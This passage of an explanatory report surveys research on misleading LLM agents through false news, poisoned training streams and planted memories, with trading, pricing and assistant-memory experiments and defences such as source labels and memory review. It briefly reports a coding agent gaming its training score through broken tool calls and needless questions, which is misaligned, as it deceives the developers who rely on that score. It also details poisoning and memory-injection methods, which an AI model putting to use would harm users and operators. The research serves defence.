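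Neither study tested a frontier model from late 2026. Wang and Saxena chose models for speed and low cost, which is reasonable for many trading agents but doesn't show how the strongest models would respond. Luna was cautious about two of the hoaxes, which suggests that models could differ widely.

### Who gains and who loses

A false report can change an agent's decision without causing a loss, so Wang and Saxena estimated the financial effect by running the GPT-4o-mini agent through two months of historical prices for six stocks. The agent started with $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. Each false report of good news made it buy $16,000–17,000 of shares, using about 80% of the money available.

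One false report made little difference to the agent's final balance, but repeated reports had larger effects. The table shows these effects as the difference from the same agent's final balance without an attack.

| Stock | Repeated false good news | Repeated false bad news |
|---|---:|---:|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
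| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| Average | +$1,309 | −$309 |

The attacker could push the agent towards buying or selling, but later price movements determined whether the owner gained or lost. False good news left the owner better off on five of the six stocks, because most of the prices rose. Micron accounts for much of the average gain, which would be $590 without it. An owner who watched only the profits might never notice the attack. The owner also took on more risk, as the largest fall in the account's value from its previous peak grew by an average of 7.9 percentage points, and by 16.7 points for Microsoft.

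The attacker doesn't automatically profit either. Someone who knows an agent is about to buy could buy first and sell to it at a higher price, but that takes money and a brokerage account, which Wang and Saxena's attacker lacks.

The test used historical prices, so the agent's orders could not move the market. This simplification is reasonable for one $16,000 order in a large company's shares, but not for thousands of agents trading at once.

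### Attackers with other kinds of access

Someone who can publish articles may be able to mislead an agent that searches for its own evidence. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested systems that search an archive of 17.4 million news articles and estimate the probability of a future event. The attacker knew which question to target and could add articles to the archive, but could not see the system's searches, search software or model. The test covered 500 questions whose answers were already known.

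One false article moved 56% of eligible forecasts across the 50% line, from "probably not" to "probably" or the reverse. A forecast was eligible if it began on the side of the line that the attacker wanted to move it away from. Five false articles moved 69–73%, depending on the system. Some of these changes would have happened anyway. Rerunning one system moved 12% of forecasts across the line, and adding five neutral articles moved 17–32%. The share moved by false articles was 41 to 54 percentage points higher than the share moved by neutral ones.

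Lu and Zhang also measured accuracy with the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one question is:

(p − y)²

Five false articles worsened the best system's average forecasting score from 0.18 to 0.37, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. However, these were small models that forecast poorly even without the false articles. A constant forecast of 15%, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.13.

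These systems responded in almost the same way whether the named publisher was a major news agency or an obscure website, although credibility signs were important in the trading tests. Lu and Zhang changed a label attached to the article, while Wang and Saxena changed the wording of the report itself, and the models and tasks also differed. The two results are compatible if a model is influenced more by how a story reads than by where it came from.

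An attacker with access to the publishing process can alter genuine news. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) changed headlines in ways that human readers would not see. Their trading system combined price forecasts with a language model's judgement of whether the news was good or bad, and it earned 19.2% over 14 months without an attack. Each test altered headlines for one stock on one day, and the researchers repeated it for every stock and day with suitable headlines. Their two attack methods reduced the final return by an average of 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points.

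One bad day can have a lasting effect because each trade changes how much money the system has for the next. In the worst case, the attack lowered the return by 17.7 percentage points, but the same process can work in the victim's favour, and in another case the attack raised the return by 4.6 points. Unlike a false report, these changes leave the headline looking normal, so a person who checked the news would see nothing wrong. The attacker also needs more access than a social media account provides, for example through a dishonest editor or control of the connection that carries the news.

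An attacker may also learn from an agent's responses. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes small but misleading changes to financial news, observes which ones affect the agent, and favours those types in later rounds. In some cases it could also alter part of the context that shapes the agent's reasoning. In a simulation of 60 days of Bitcoin trading, the program changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.67%), only three more than the 13 (21.67%) it changed without feedback.

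When the agent also received a summary of past price patterns, the attack's success rate fell to 18.33%, or 11 decisions. Comparing a report with other evidence may therefore help, but a difference of five days is too small to show how much. Returns are again a poor measure of the attack. The agent earned 23.5% with clean news and 22.3% under the strongest attack, while weaker attacks happened to raise its return to as much as 52.7%.

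In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) assumed the deepest access, with the attacker controlling parts of the operator's own system, including its news tools, account records and stored memory. To test false news, they replaced the news and social media posts that reached the agent but left the prices unchanged. Agents traded about 100 US stocks for a month, starting with $5,000.

Over one month of trading, an agent that chose its own tools and steps earned 5.26% with false news, less than the 7.81% it earned without news and the 11.59% it earned with genuine news. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% with false news. It also spread its money more widely, with its largest holding averaging 13% of the portfolio, compared with 41% for the first agent. A fixed procedure may limit the damage from a false report even if the agent believes it, although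 one month of trading without fees is weak evidence about returns.

Attackers with greater access did not have higher success rates in these studies. Liu and colleagues' attacker could learn from the agent, yet it changed fewer decisions than Wang and Saxena's, which could only post. But Liu and colleagues required each false item to stay close to a genuine one, and their agent traded a different asset. The rates come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the attackers or the agents.

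False evidence can also affect businesses that never receive it. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated companies that use language models to set prices. One company could edit the market information that a rival's agent read, perhaps through a firm that supplies market data, but could not give the agent instructions. In some tests it added a sentence of market commentary, such as a claim that demand was weakening, although demand in the simulation never changed.

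Lee and Park measured the result with an index of average profit across all the companies:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit, πᴺ the profit when each company sets its best price independently, and πᴹ the profit when they set prices together to maximize joint profit. An index of 0 means ordinary competition, and 1 means the highest joint profit. When both companies used Google's Gemma 2 9B, one gloomy comment lowered the index from −0.15 to −3.84. The agent that read the comment changed its price, its rival responded, and profits fell far below the competitive level.

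Larger models were not consistently safer. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the second smallest reacted most strongly and the largest least. Even changing how the same prices appeared on the page could alter an agent's decisions, and for one model these changes raised profits. Lee and Park got these results in simulated markets and don't claim that companies use this method today.

### Many agents reading one feed

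Investors normally disagree about the news, so someone who wants to sell can usually find a buyer. Trading agents may disagree less, since many of them run on one of a few similar models. This is partly why Wang and Saxena expect a single false report to make many agents trade the same way at once. Their attack study did not measure this effect, and its financial test followed only one account at a time. Its closest evidence is that the same false items changed the decisions of four models from three companies.

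In the companion study, Wang and Saxena measured the effect in a simulated market. Each agent held 300 shares worth $100 each and made a decision every four minutes, but the agents did not all decide at once. Each bought or sold as often as Luna, DeepSeek or Gemini had in the earlier tests. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, and bought more the further it fell.

After one false report, 100 agents that behaved like DeepSeek caused a price fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs. That share rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300. Results for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these. With 400 agents, the price fell about 9.6% on average, then recovered within minutes as other traders bought. The agents' owners lost 5.2% of the value of their holdings compared with investors who did nothing.

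Much of the damage came from how fast the agents sold. The 400 agents held 120,000 shares in total. When a single seller sold the same number over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the price fell by only 2.6%. The other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price was below $100, so they could absorb those sales once the price had fallen by 200/80, or $2.50. The false report reached about 93% of the agents, which sold roughly 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 a second. For the other traders to absorb sales at that rate, the price would have to fall by about $5.80. The actual fall was larger, partly because the simulated market became more sensitive to each order as prices grew more volatile.

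Mixing the three models barely helped, and 200 agents still caused a crash in 92% of runs. Giving each agent its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes helped more. With that change, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, although 600 did so in 97%. Varying the agents' investment styles reduced the crash rate for 200 DeepSeek agents to 4%, but 400 still caused a crash in every run.

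These numbers apply to a thinly traded stock. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the trading-agent accounts that Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but real customers own different stocks and use different models. No one has shown a false report causing such a crash among LLM agents in a real market.

The result also depends on how the model responds to a particular report. The 2013 tweet caused a crash in every run with 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents, but it had no effect in a market where all the agents behaved like Luna, because they waited for confirmation.

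## How can a stream poison a model that learns from it?

If an agent's model learns from the news, a false report may cause it to keep mishandling genuine stories long after the report has left its context. Most research on this kind of data poisoning uses models far smaller than an LLM, such as spam filters, because their learning is simple enough to analyse exactly.

### How one item affects later predictions

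Many online learners use a rule called online gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇ℓ(θ(t); x(t), y(t))

Here θ(t) is the model's parameters just before item t arrives, and θ(t+1) is the parameters just after. Each item has an input x(t), such as an email, and an answer y(t), such as "spam". The loss ℓ measures how far the model's prediction was from that answer. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction of parameter change that increases the loss fastest, so the formula subtracts it to move the parameters the opposite way. The learning rate η sets the step size.

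The update rule works the same way whether or not the label is correct. If someone labels a genuine invoice as spam, the update makes the model more likely to treat similar invoices as spam. Every later update builds on those altered parameters.

The thermostat described earlier follows the same rule. Its only parameter is its estimate of the usual temperature, its loss is half the squared difference between that estimate and the new reading, and η is 0.1. After k more readings, a fraction (1 − η)ᵏ of a false reading's effect remains. Ten correct readings leave about 35% of the effect, and fifty leave about 0.5%.

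The order of the items also matters. Suppose the estimate is 20 degrees. A reading of 10 followed by one of 30 moves it to 19 and then to 20.1. The same readings in the opposite order move it to 21 and then to 19.9. With a constant learning rate, later items have more influence on the final estimate. Some learners take smaller steps over time, and if the steps shrink fast enough, the earliest items have the most influence.

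In more complex models, a false item can also change what the model learns from genuine ones, because the gradient depends on the current parameters.

### What a cap can and can't do

A running mean shows how much a simple limit can help. Suppose genuine readings average 0 and always stay within 3 units of it. An attacker replaces 5% of them with readings of size A. In the long run, the mean settles around:

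0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × A = 0.05A

False readings of 100 units therefore shift the mean by 5. If the system first caps every reading at 3 units, the largest possible shift is 0.05 × 3, or 0.15. The cap works without identifying the false readings, and it doesn't change genuine readings that are within the limit.

The cap makes the estimate wrong when the true level rises above it. If the true level rises to 10, the system cuts every genuine reading to 3, so the estimate stays at least 7 units too low for as long as the new conditions last. With no cap and no attacker, the estimate would reach 10.

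Another option is a bounded update, which limits how far one item can move the estimate. If the system treats every reading as at most 3 units from the current estimate, and η is 0.1, one reading can move the estimate by no more than 0.3. After the rise to 10, the estimate takes 24 readings to come within 3 units of the new level, compared with 12 without the limit. It eventually reaches the new level, but a long run of false readings could move it just as far and as fast.

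### Judging the final model or every prediction

The harm from a false item also depends on when people use the model. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes between two settings. In the semi-online setting, a developer trains a model on a stream and uses only the final version, so only that version's errors count. In the fully online setting, the model makes predictions while it learns, so its errors count throughout. A tool that forecasts share prices might work this way.

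Suppose a false item causes a day of bad forecasts before genuine data correct the model. Someone who uses the model every day receives all of those forecasts, but a developer who releases only the version from the end of the month is unaffected unless the bad day was the last one.

Wang and Chaudhuri tested linear classifiers, which separate two kinds of item with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The tasks included separating spam from other email and handwritten 1s from 7s. Each stream had 400 items, and the classifiers were more than 90% accurate without an attack. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance, along with the learning rule and any defences, and could alter a limited number of items within a permitted range.

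Attacks that took the order of the stream into account did more damage than attacks that ignored it or just reversed some labels. They were highly effective on three of the four datasets, but not on an artificial one with only two features. It was easier to damage the final model than to cause errors throughout the stream. Learners whose steps shrank quickly were more vulnerable.

Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that both weaknesses arise because the model depends heavily on a few items. They suggest predicting with an average of many recent versions of the model, but did not test this defence. Their attacker knows the stream's future data in advance, which is unrealistic for most live streams.

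### Attackers who can't see the future

In Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, the attacker sees each item as it arrives, and the model's current parameters, but not what comes next. Zhang and colleagues treat this attacker as a controller, like a driver who keeps a car on course by repeatedly correcting the steering. The attacker wants to bring the model close to a chosen target while altering the data as little as possible, and tries to minimise the total of a cost paid at each step:

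cost = λ × (distance from the target) + (size of the alteration)

The weight λ expresses how much the attacker cares about reaching the target.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on ten streams of 300 items, using classifiers and models that group similar items together. They compared an attacker who planned from past data with one who knew the whole stream in advance. The first attacker did almost as well as the second on the seven streams where there was enough computing time to plan far ahead, but did worse on the other three. In a separate artificial example, the total loss (lower is better for the attacker) was 3,643 without any alterations, 1,265 for the attacker who planned from past data and 1,256 for the one who knew the future.

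Hiding future data from an attacker therefore gives little protection if they resemble past data. In these tests they did, because the source of the data never changed. On a drifting stream, past data would be less useful to the attacker, but also to anyone trying to decide what normal data look like.

Among other advantages, the attacker could alter every item and faced a model with no defences. But the successful attacks made their largest alterations early and needed only small ones later, so a monitor may be most likely to notice an attack when it starts.

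### Sudden failure under steady pressure

A poisoned model may show few signs of trouble before it fails. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, analysed a stream in which a "teacher" supplies the correct answers, an attacker alters them, and a "student" model learns from the result. Let d be the distance between the student and the teacher, as a fraction of the distance between the teacher and the attacker's target. For a simple linear model that learns from very large batches, the long-run result is:

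d = 1 / (C + 1)

C is the attacker's penalty for altering answers. As C falls, the student's parameters move smoothly towards the target. They are a quarter of the way there when C is 3 and halfway there when C is 1.

A classifier's accuracy changes much more suddenly. Suppose the attacker wants the student to give the opposite of every correct answer. Until the parameters reach the halfway point, the correct answer outweighs the false one for every input, so accuracy stays at 100%. Just beyond that point, the false answer outweighs the correct one for every input, and accuracy drops to zero. An owner who tracked only accuracy would get no warning, but one who also tracked the parameters might see them moving.

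With smaller batches, accuracy fell less abruptly, but attacks had more effect. When C was 1, d was 0.50 for very large batches, about 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.75 for single items. Large batches help only when the attacker has to make the same alteration to a whole batch and so can't tailor it to each item.

Clean data also help. When C is 1, d falls from 0.50 to 0.33 if the attacker can alter only half of each large batch and doesn't compensate with larger alterations.

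Margiotta and colleagues also found that accuracy fell sharply when they attacked image classifiers, including mid-sized neural networks in which only the last layer was still learning. They didn't test defences or include ordinary drift in the data.

### When filters resist poisoning

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) examines four ways to restrict the data a linear classifier learns from. It first considers the semi-online setting, where an attacker can add items anywhere in the stream and wants to steer the final model to a chosen target.

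| Defence | What the model may learn from | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Inputs below a maximum size | Slows poisoning but never prevents it |
| Trusted labelling | Inputs labelled by a trusted person or program | Depends on which inputs the attacker can supply |
| Distance from the centre | Items close to the average for their class | Can be complete if the limit is tight, but fails if it is loose |
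| Slab | Items close to their class average, measured only along the line between the two averages | As above, but works with a wider range of limits |

A size limit is weak because small items can still push the model in a harmful direction, and the attacker can send more of them. The number needed also grows slowly as the attacker tries to get closer to the target model. If 50 false items cut the remaining distance to a tenth of what it was at the start, about 100 would cut it to a hundredth. The cap on the running mean gave better protection because the attacker controlled only 5% of the readings, and genuine ones kept pulling the estimate back. Here only the final model counted, so genuine data might not correct it in time.

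The other three defences can stop an attack, however many items the attacker sends, when no item that could pass the filter would move the model towards the attacker's target. If the limit is loose, some harmful items get through and poisoning can again be rapid. In tests on real data, the slab filter could resist attacks while still accepting 70–80% of genuine items.

The distance and slab filters both relied on an initial set of clean data, which the attacker couldn't alter, to establish what was normal. If a live stream drifts away from that data for benign reasons, the filters could reject the new items that the model most needs to learn from.

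### Why easier problems are safer

Wang and colleagues then tested a more limited attacker in the fully online setting. False items made up 10% of the stream and could arrive only at fixed points, and the attacker didn't know the future data. The result depended heavily on how quickly the model could learn the task from genuine items.

Two extreme cases illustrate this. In both, the model has only a size limit and receives one false item for every ten genuine ones. In the easy case, every input is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is its sign. The model can learn the whole rule from any genuine item, so the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the genuine items.

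In the hard case, the data have 10,000 features, but each genuine item contains only one of them. The attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million genuine items with a probability above 99%. Each feature appears about 100 times in those items, but this isn't enough to undo the damage, because a false item can affect many features at once while a genuine item corrects only one.

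Experiments on real data showed the same pattern. Errors were lowest on a breast-cancer dataset with nine features and highest on film reviews with 100. Images of digits and clothing came in between despite having 784 features, because their structure is more regular, so the number of features alone is a poor guide to the risk. With weak defences, an attacker could cause more errors on the film reviews than there were false items in the stream.

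Filters usually worked best when they kept 70% or 90% of genuine items. Stricter filters discarded so much genuine data that the model learned slowly, and looser filters let attackers poison it faster.

### What the record shows about Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay began posting racist and other offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. A spokesperson said these users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

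The Tay case shows that hostile users can quickly corrupt a public chatbot's output, but the public evidence doesn't establish that they changed its parameters, as online poisoning would. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that users got some of the offensive messages by asking Tay to repeat their words, which doesn't require any learning. Tay produced others without such a request, and those could have come from changes to the model, from the conversation Tay was responding to, or from its earlier training. Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw.

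### Models that learn from their users today

The studies from 2018 to 2023 used linear classifiers, clustering models and image networks. No published work appears to test their results on a current LLM agent that learns from a live stream. The results also don't cover storing new information as text in a memory, as many agents do. However, recent work shows how language models can go wrong when they learn from their users.

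Some commercial agents already learn this way. Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on billions of tokens from users' interactions and produces a new version every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, the training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to last and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. But the agent also learned to game its training score, even though no attacker was involved. It made broken tool calls to avoid negative scores and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

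*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small language-model agents through 127 simulated runs of up to a year. During the day, the agents worked on tasks such as online shopping, and each night they trained on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted as good. When the agents judged their own work, they improved at first and then got worse.

Kongsilp also built separate judges that read the users' reactions. One version mistook polite thanks for approval, and three of the five agents that relied on it collapsed after the first night of training. For two weeks, a better version kept four out of five agents close to the level of those that learned only from real successes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of agents that judged themselves. Their lessons were still accurate, but there were too few of them.

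Across 97 two-week shopping runs, agents generally ended up worse when more of their lessons came from failed attempts, with a rank correlation of −0.81. In other tests, where the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed the task, 80% of the lessons the judge accepted came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. In the update rule, x(t) was genuine but y(t) was wrong, even though nobody meant to mislead the model. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, so the rate of decline may not apply to larger ones.

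*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied a hostile user who could ask a model questions and vote its answers up or down, but couldn't write the answers or edit the training data. Hillel and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a mix of these votes and ordinary feedback.

When 200 of the 2,000 items in a set were hostile, the model chose a false statement about an invented subject in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5% before the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test changed little, so a routine check of its abilities would probably not have revealed the problem.

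The number of hostile items mattered more than their share of the data. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 hostile items with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. By contrast, cutting the share of false items from 5% to 1% would reduce the shift in the running mean by four-fifths. The two may differ because every genuine reading pulls the mean back towards the truth, whereas most ordinary feedback has nothing to do with the attacker's claim. Hillel and colleagues suggest this explanation, and it matches the hard case in Wang and colleagues' analysis, where each genuine item repairs little of the damage.

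The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False facts and news did not carry over to these open answers when the training set had up to 5,000 items, even if 40% of the items were hostile. In a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile items out of 10,000, the false claims appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to promote, and 200 hostile items were enough to put a known security flaw into 60% of the model's solutions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a habit that a model already has than to replace what it knows.

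The training method may matter too. Hillel and colleagues report that a second common method produced an effect of only about 11% on multiple-choice questions. They also didn't test commercial systems, which may filter feedback and can learn from far more than 10,000 items.

In *Layer of Truth* (2025), language models continued training on text that contained false facts. At first, they gave fluent but false explanations. After more training, their writing became repetitive and incoherent, but they still gave the false answers. An owner who waited for the writing to deteriorate would therefore discover the poisoning only after the model had been giving convincing false answers for some time.

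## How can false content last in an agent's memory?

An agent can learn even when its model never changes, because the software around the model saves text and shows it to the model again later. It usually saves notes after each session, meaning one task or conversation, and retrieves some of them before the next. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two equations:

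Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here τₜ is the record of session t, including what the agent read, and U is the procedure that turns the old memory Mₜ₋₁ into the new memory Mₜ. The user's request is xₜ, and ρ is the procedure that selects the memories cₜ that the model receives with the request.

### A wrong closing time

Suppose a user asks an agent for the address of the nearest passport office. The agent finds it in an online directory, which also wrongly lists the closing time as 4 pm instead of 6 pm. After the session, the memory system saves a note with the address and the listed closing time, but not their source.

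Three weeks later, the user asks the agent to arrange a visit to the passport office. The memory system finds the note because it resembles the request, and adds it to the context. The user works until 4:30, so the agent books a morning visit and the user loses half a day's work. The agent then records in a second note that the user goes to the passport office in the morning because it closes early. Two notes now support the same mistake, and they look like separate pieces of evidence.

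Whether false content lasts in an agent's memory depends on how the agent writes and retrieves its notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four cases in which an agent writes a note: it is explicitly asked to, it has a standing instruction to keep useful information, it compresses a long conversation, or it turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. In all but the first case, the model decides what to keep. To retrieve notes, some systems search by meaning, some have another model choose, and others put every note in the context.

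### Compared with a single injection or a poisoned model

A hidden instruction or false report that an agent saves to memory can return in any later session. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which ended in April 2026, tested attacks across sessions, but researchers have since published several that do.

Saving a claim can also remove the signs that would make someone doubt it. An agent that searches the web to answer a question can link to its source, and the user may see that the source is poor. If the agent answers from memory, the same claim looks like something it already knew. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this "source laundering" in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*.

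An agent may not notice false content in its own memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of an agent that handles images and text. Distorted records raised the agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record, so they looked well supported. When the model checked its own work, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases. Even after learning that an answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the answering step rather than the memory.

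Poisoned parameters are harder to inspect than notes, which their owner can read and delete. A poisoned model has no single line to remove, so its owner may have to retrain it or return to an earlier version. Even with notes, deletion helps only if someone suspects the false note and finds every other note based on it.

### What the 2026 experiments found

Real businesses are already trying to plant memories that make AI assistants favour them in later conversations. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that its researchers had found 50 such attempts by 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. Microsoft did not measure how many attempts succeeded.

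Researchers have measured the success of these attacks in controlled tests. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) gave hostile documents to AI assistants. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent hostile messages to simulated office assistants. Dash and colleagues tested two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, and Yang and colleagues followed a single hostile item through sequences of up to 60 tasks. The attackers in these studies could only supply material for the agent to read, whereas the attacker in TradeTrap could alter stored records directly.

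| Study | Agents | Attacker's access | Stored | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues, preferences and beliefs | Six large models | A document | 64–99.8% | 41–74% of all attempts |
| Pulipaka and colleagues, actions | Six large models | A document | 6.5–97% | 3–66% of all attempts |
| Dash and colleagues | OpenClaw | Outside content | 34% | 17% of stored items |
| Dash and colleagues | Hermes | Outside content | 67% | 65% of stored items |
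| Torres and colleagues | Five memory systems, four models | An email or calendar invitation | 98% | About 60% activated |
| Yang and colleagues | Five memory systems, GPT-5.6 Luna | One tool result | 61–99% | 8–21% of later tasks |

The last column can't be used to rank the agents because the studies measure different things. Pulipaka and colleagues' figures also cover only later requests related to the false memory.

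An attack has to pass three steps, so its overall chance of success is roughly:

P(effect) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of false preferences and beliefs. On related requests, the system retrieved 92% of the stored items and the model used 54% of those, so it used about 50% of all the false items. On unrelated requests, the system retrieved only 6% and the model used none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the memories meant to change its actions. Most of its protection came from refusing to save them, since it used 60% of those retrieved on related tasks.

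Pulipaka and colleagues also planted memories in the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, succeeding in 24 of 25 attempts on each. They chose attacks that had already worked in the main tests, so the results show that the attack works on real products but not how often it would succeed.

The closest match to the wrong closing time is a false statement that contains no command. OpenClaw stored 8.33% of these, and 5.93% of the stored ones affected a later session, or about 0.5% of all attempts. Hermes stored 64.50%, and 42.12% of those affected a later session, or about 27% of all attempts. Both agents used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference came from the software around it. Hermes saves more freely and loads its saved memory into every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to.

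Here too, searching for commands misses many attacks. When Torres and colleagues asked a ChatGPT model to look for prompt injection in their hostile messages, it detected 85% of those written as orders but only 6% of those written as facts or polite requests.

A false item can have less effect when the memory already holds many other entries. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the hostile item affected no more than 5.3% of later tasks. That rate still matters over time, since the attacker succeeded at least once in 45% of the task sequences with the most vulnerable system. None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2 or a GPT-6 model.

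### When agents read what other agents wrote

An agent may save a false claim and repeat it in a post, where other agents read it and save it too. This can happen on a large scale on Moltbook, a discussion site populated mainly by AI agents. The site opened in late January 2026 and claimed more than 1.5 million registered agents within weeks.

Zhang and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook and let OpenClaw agents browse it. OpenClaw regularly checks its feeds in the background, by default in the same session as the user's own conversation. The researchers posted ordinary misinformation about software security, finance and academic references, with no hidden instructions. In the worst conditions, the misinformation misled agents within the same session in 61% of cases, agents saved it to long-term memory in 91%, and it influenced a later session in 76%. Apparent agreement among other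 users had the strongest immediate effect.

These rates are far above the 8.33% that Dash and colleagues found for false facts in OpenClaw, but they are maximums and come from an earlier version of the software and a setting full of votes and replies. False posts still influenced later sessions when they were mixed with harmless ones, though a typical feed would probably produce lower rates than these.

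Evidence from the real Moltbook is mixed. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies. The agents also posted more after getting many upvotes, and their posts drifted away from their stated personas. But *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes the site as more like a set of broadcasts than a conversation, with weak interaction and little sign of lasting memory or relationships. Agents there do react to one another, but these findings don't show a false fact passing from one agent's memory to another's.

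Agents can also spread an idea deliberately. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) set up teams of six coding agents and instructed one agent in each team to promote an idea. They counted another agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea. Enthusiasm for whale conservation spread more easily than harmful ideas such as AI supremacy, which Gemini 3 Flash adopted but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Few ideas survived when they had to pass through one agent to reach the rest. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all spread.

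Agent-written text may also eventually reach a model's parameters. *The Moltbook Files* warns that developers routinely collect social media posts for training without filtering them by provenance (verifiable information about where an item came from and who issued it).

### Errors that build up without an attacker

The directory in the passport example was merely wrong, and the agent made the error worse by itself. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an agent kept reading from and writing to its own store until 99% of the records were false. After the starting point, the agent wrote every false record in good faith, so a detector trained to find planted content would have had nothing to find.

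A false value can last in an agent's memory when the agent discards the data needed to correct it. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models kept a running account and compressed their notes after each step, which discarded the original figures. One wrong subtotal spoiled an average of about seven steps out of eight in the longest chains. Correcting it at the end repaired at most 19% of the damage, because the models no longer had the figures they needed to redo the work. The same chains without the wrong subtotal produced no errors, so repeated compression doesn't have to create errors on its own.

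Agents can also introduce false content themselves. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an agent may draw a faulty rule from experience, follow it in later tasks, and then derive the same rule again from the results. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that a driving agent performed worse when it learned from its own flawed attempts than when it learned from error-free records. Choosing more carefully which attempts to save helped, but some errors were still saved.

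### Labels, review, expiry and rollback

A source label would change the passport note to "closes at 4 pm, according to an online directory, not confirmed". The agent could then check the office's own website before booking. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal from the security company Forcepoint to store each memory with its source, a risk score and a record of whether the user confirmed it. If a new memory contradicted an old one, the system would hold the new one until the user decided. The article gives no measurements of how well this works.

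Pulipaka and colleagues tested a simpler kind of label, which marked outside text as untrusted when the assistant read it. They told the assistant not to form memories from marked text. They also tested carefully refined instructions without the markers. The table gives the share of false preferences and beliefs that each model stored. The adaptive attacker revised its attack for each defence.

| Model | No defence | Refined instructions | Refined instructions, adaptive attacker | Markers | Markers, adaptive attacker |
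|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 69.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 4.8% | 3.2% |

The best defense depends on the model. Markers worked much better than refined instructions for Kimi K2.6 against an adaptive attacker, but much worse for GPT-5.4. With the refined instructions, the models still saved what users directly asked them to remember. But an agent on a live feed may also need to remember true facts from outside text, such as correct closing times, and this result doesn't show how often the instructions would prevent that.

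Labels also take up space. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, giving the source priority in the compressed notes delayed the spread of the error only until the notes ran out of room.

Reviewing memories before storing them is more selective. Torres and colleagues had a model score each proposed memory on criteria including its source, its potential for harm and whether it contradicted other memories. Fixed rules and another model then decided whether to store it. With three of the four models tested, the strictest version cut the share of hostile messages stored from nearly all to an average of 15%, but with the small Llama 3.1 8B, 77% were still stored. Screening memories again at retrieval reduced the attack's overall success rate to below 12% with the three stronger models and to 20% with Llama. The agents remained almost as useful in a simulated working week. However, the attackers didn't know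 about the defence, and Pulipaka and colleagues' results show that this can matter a lot.

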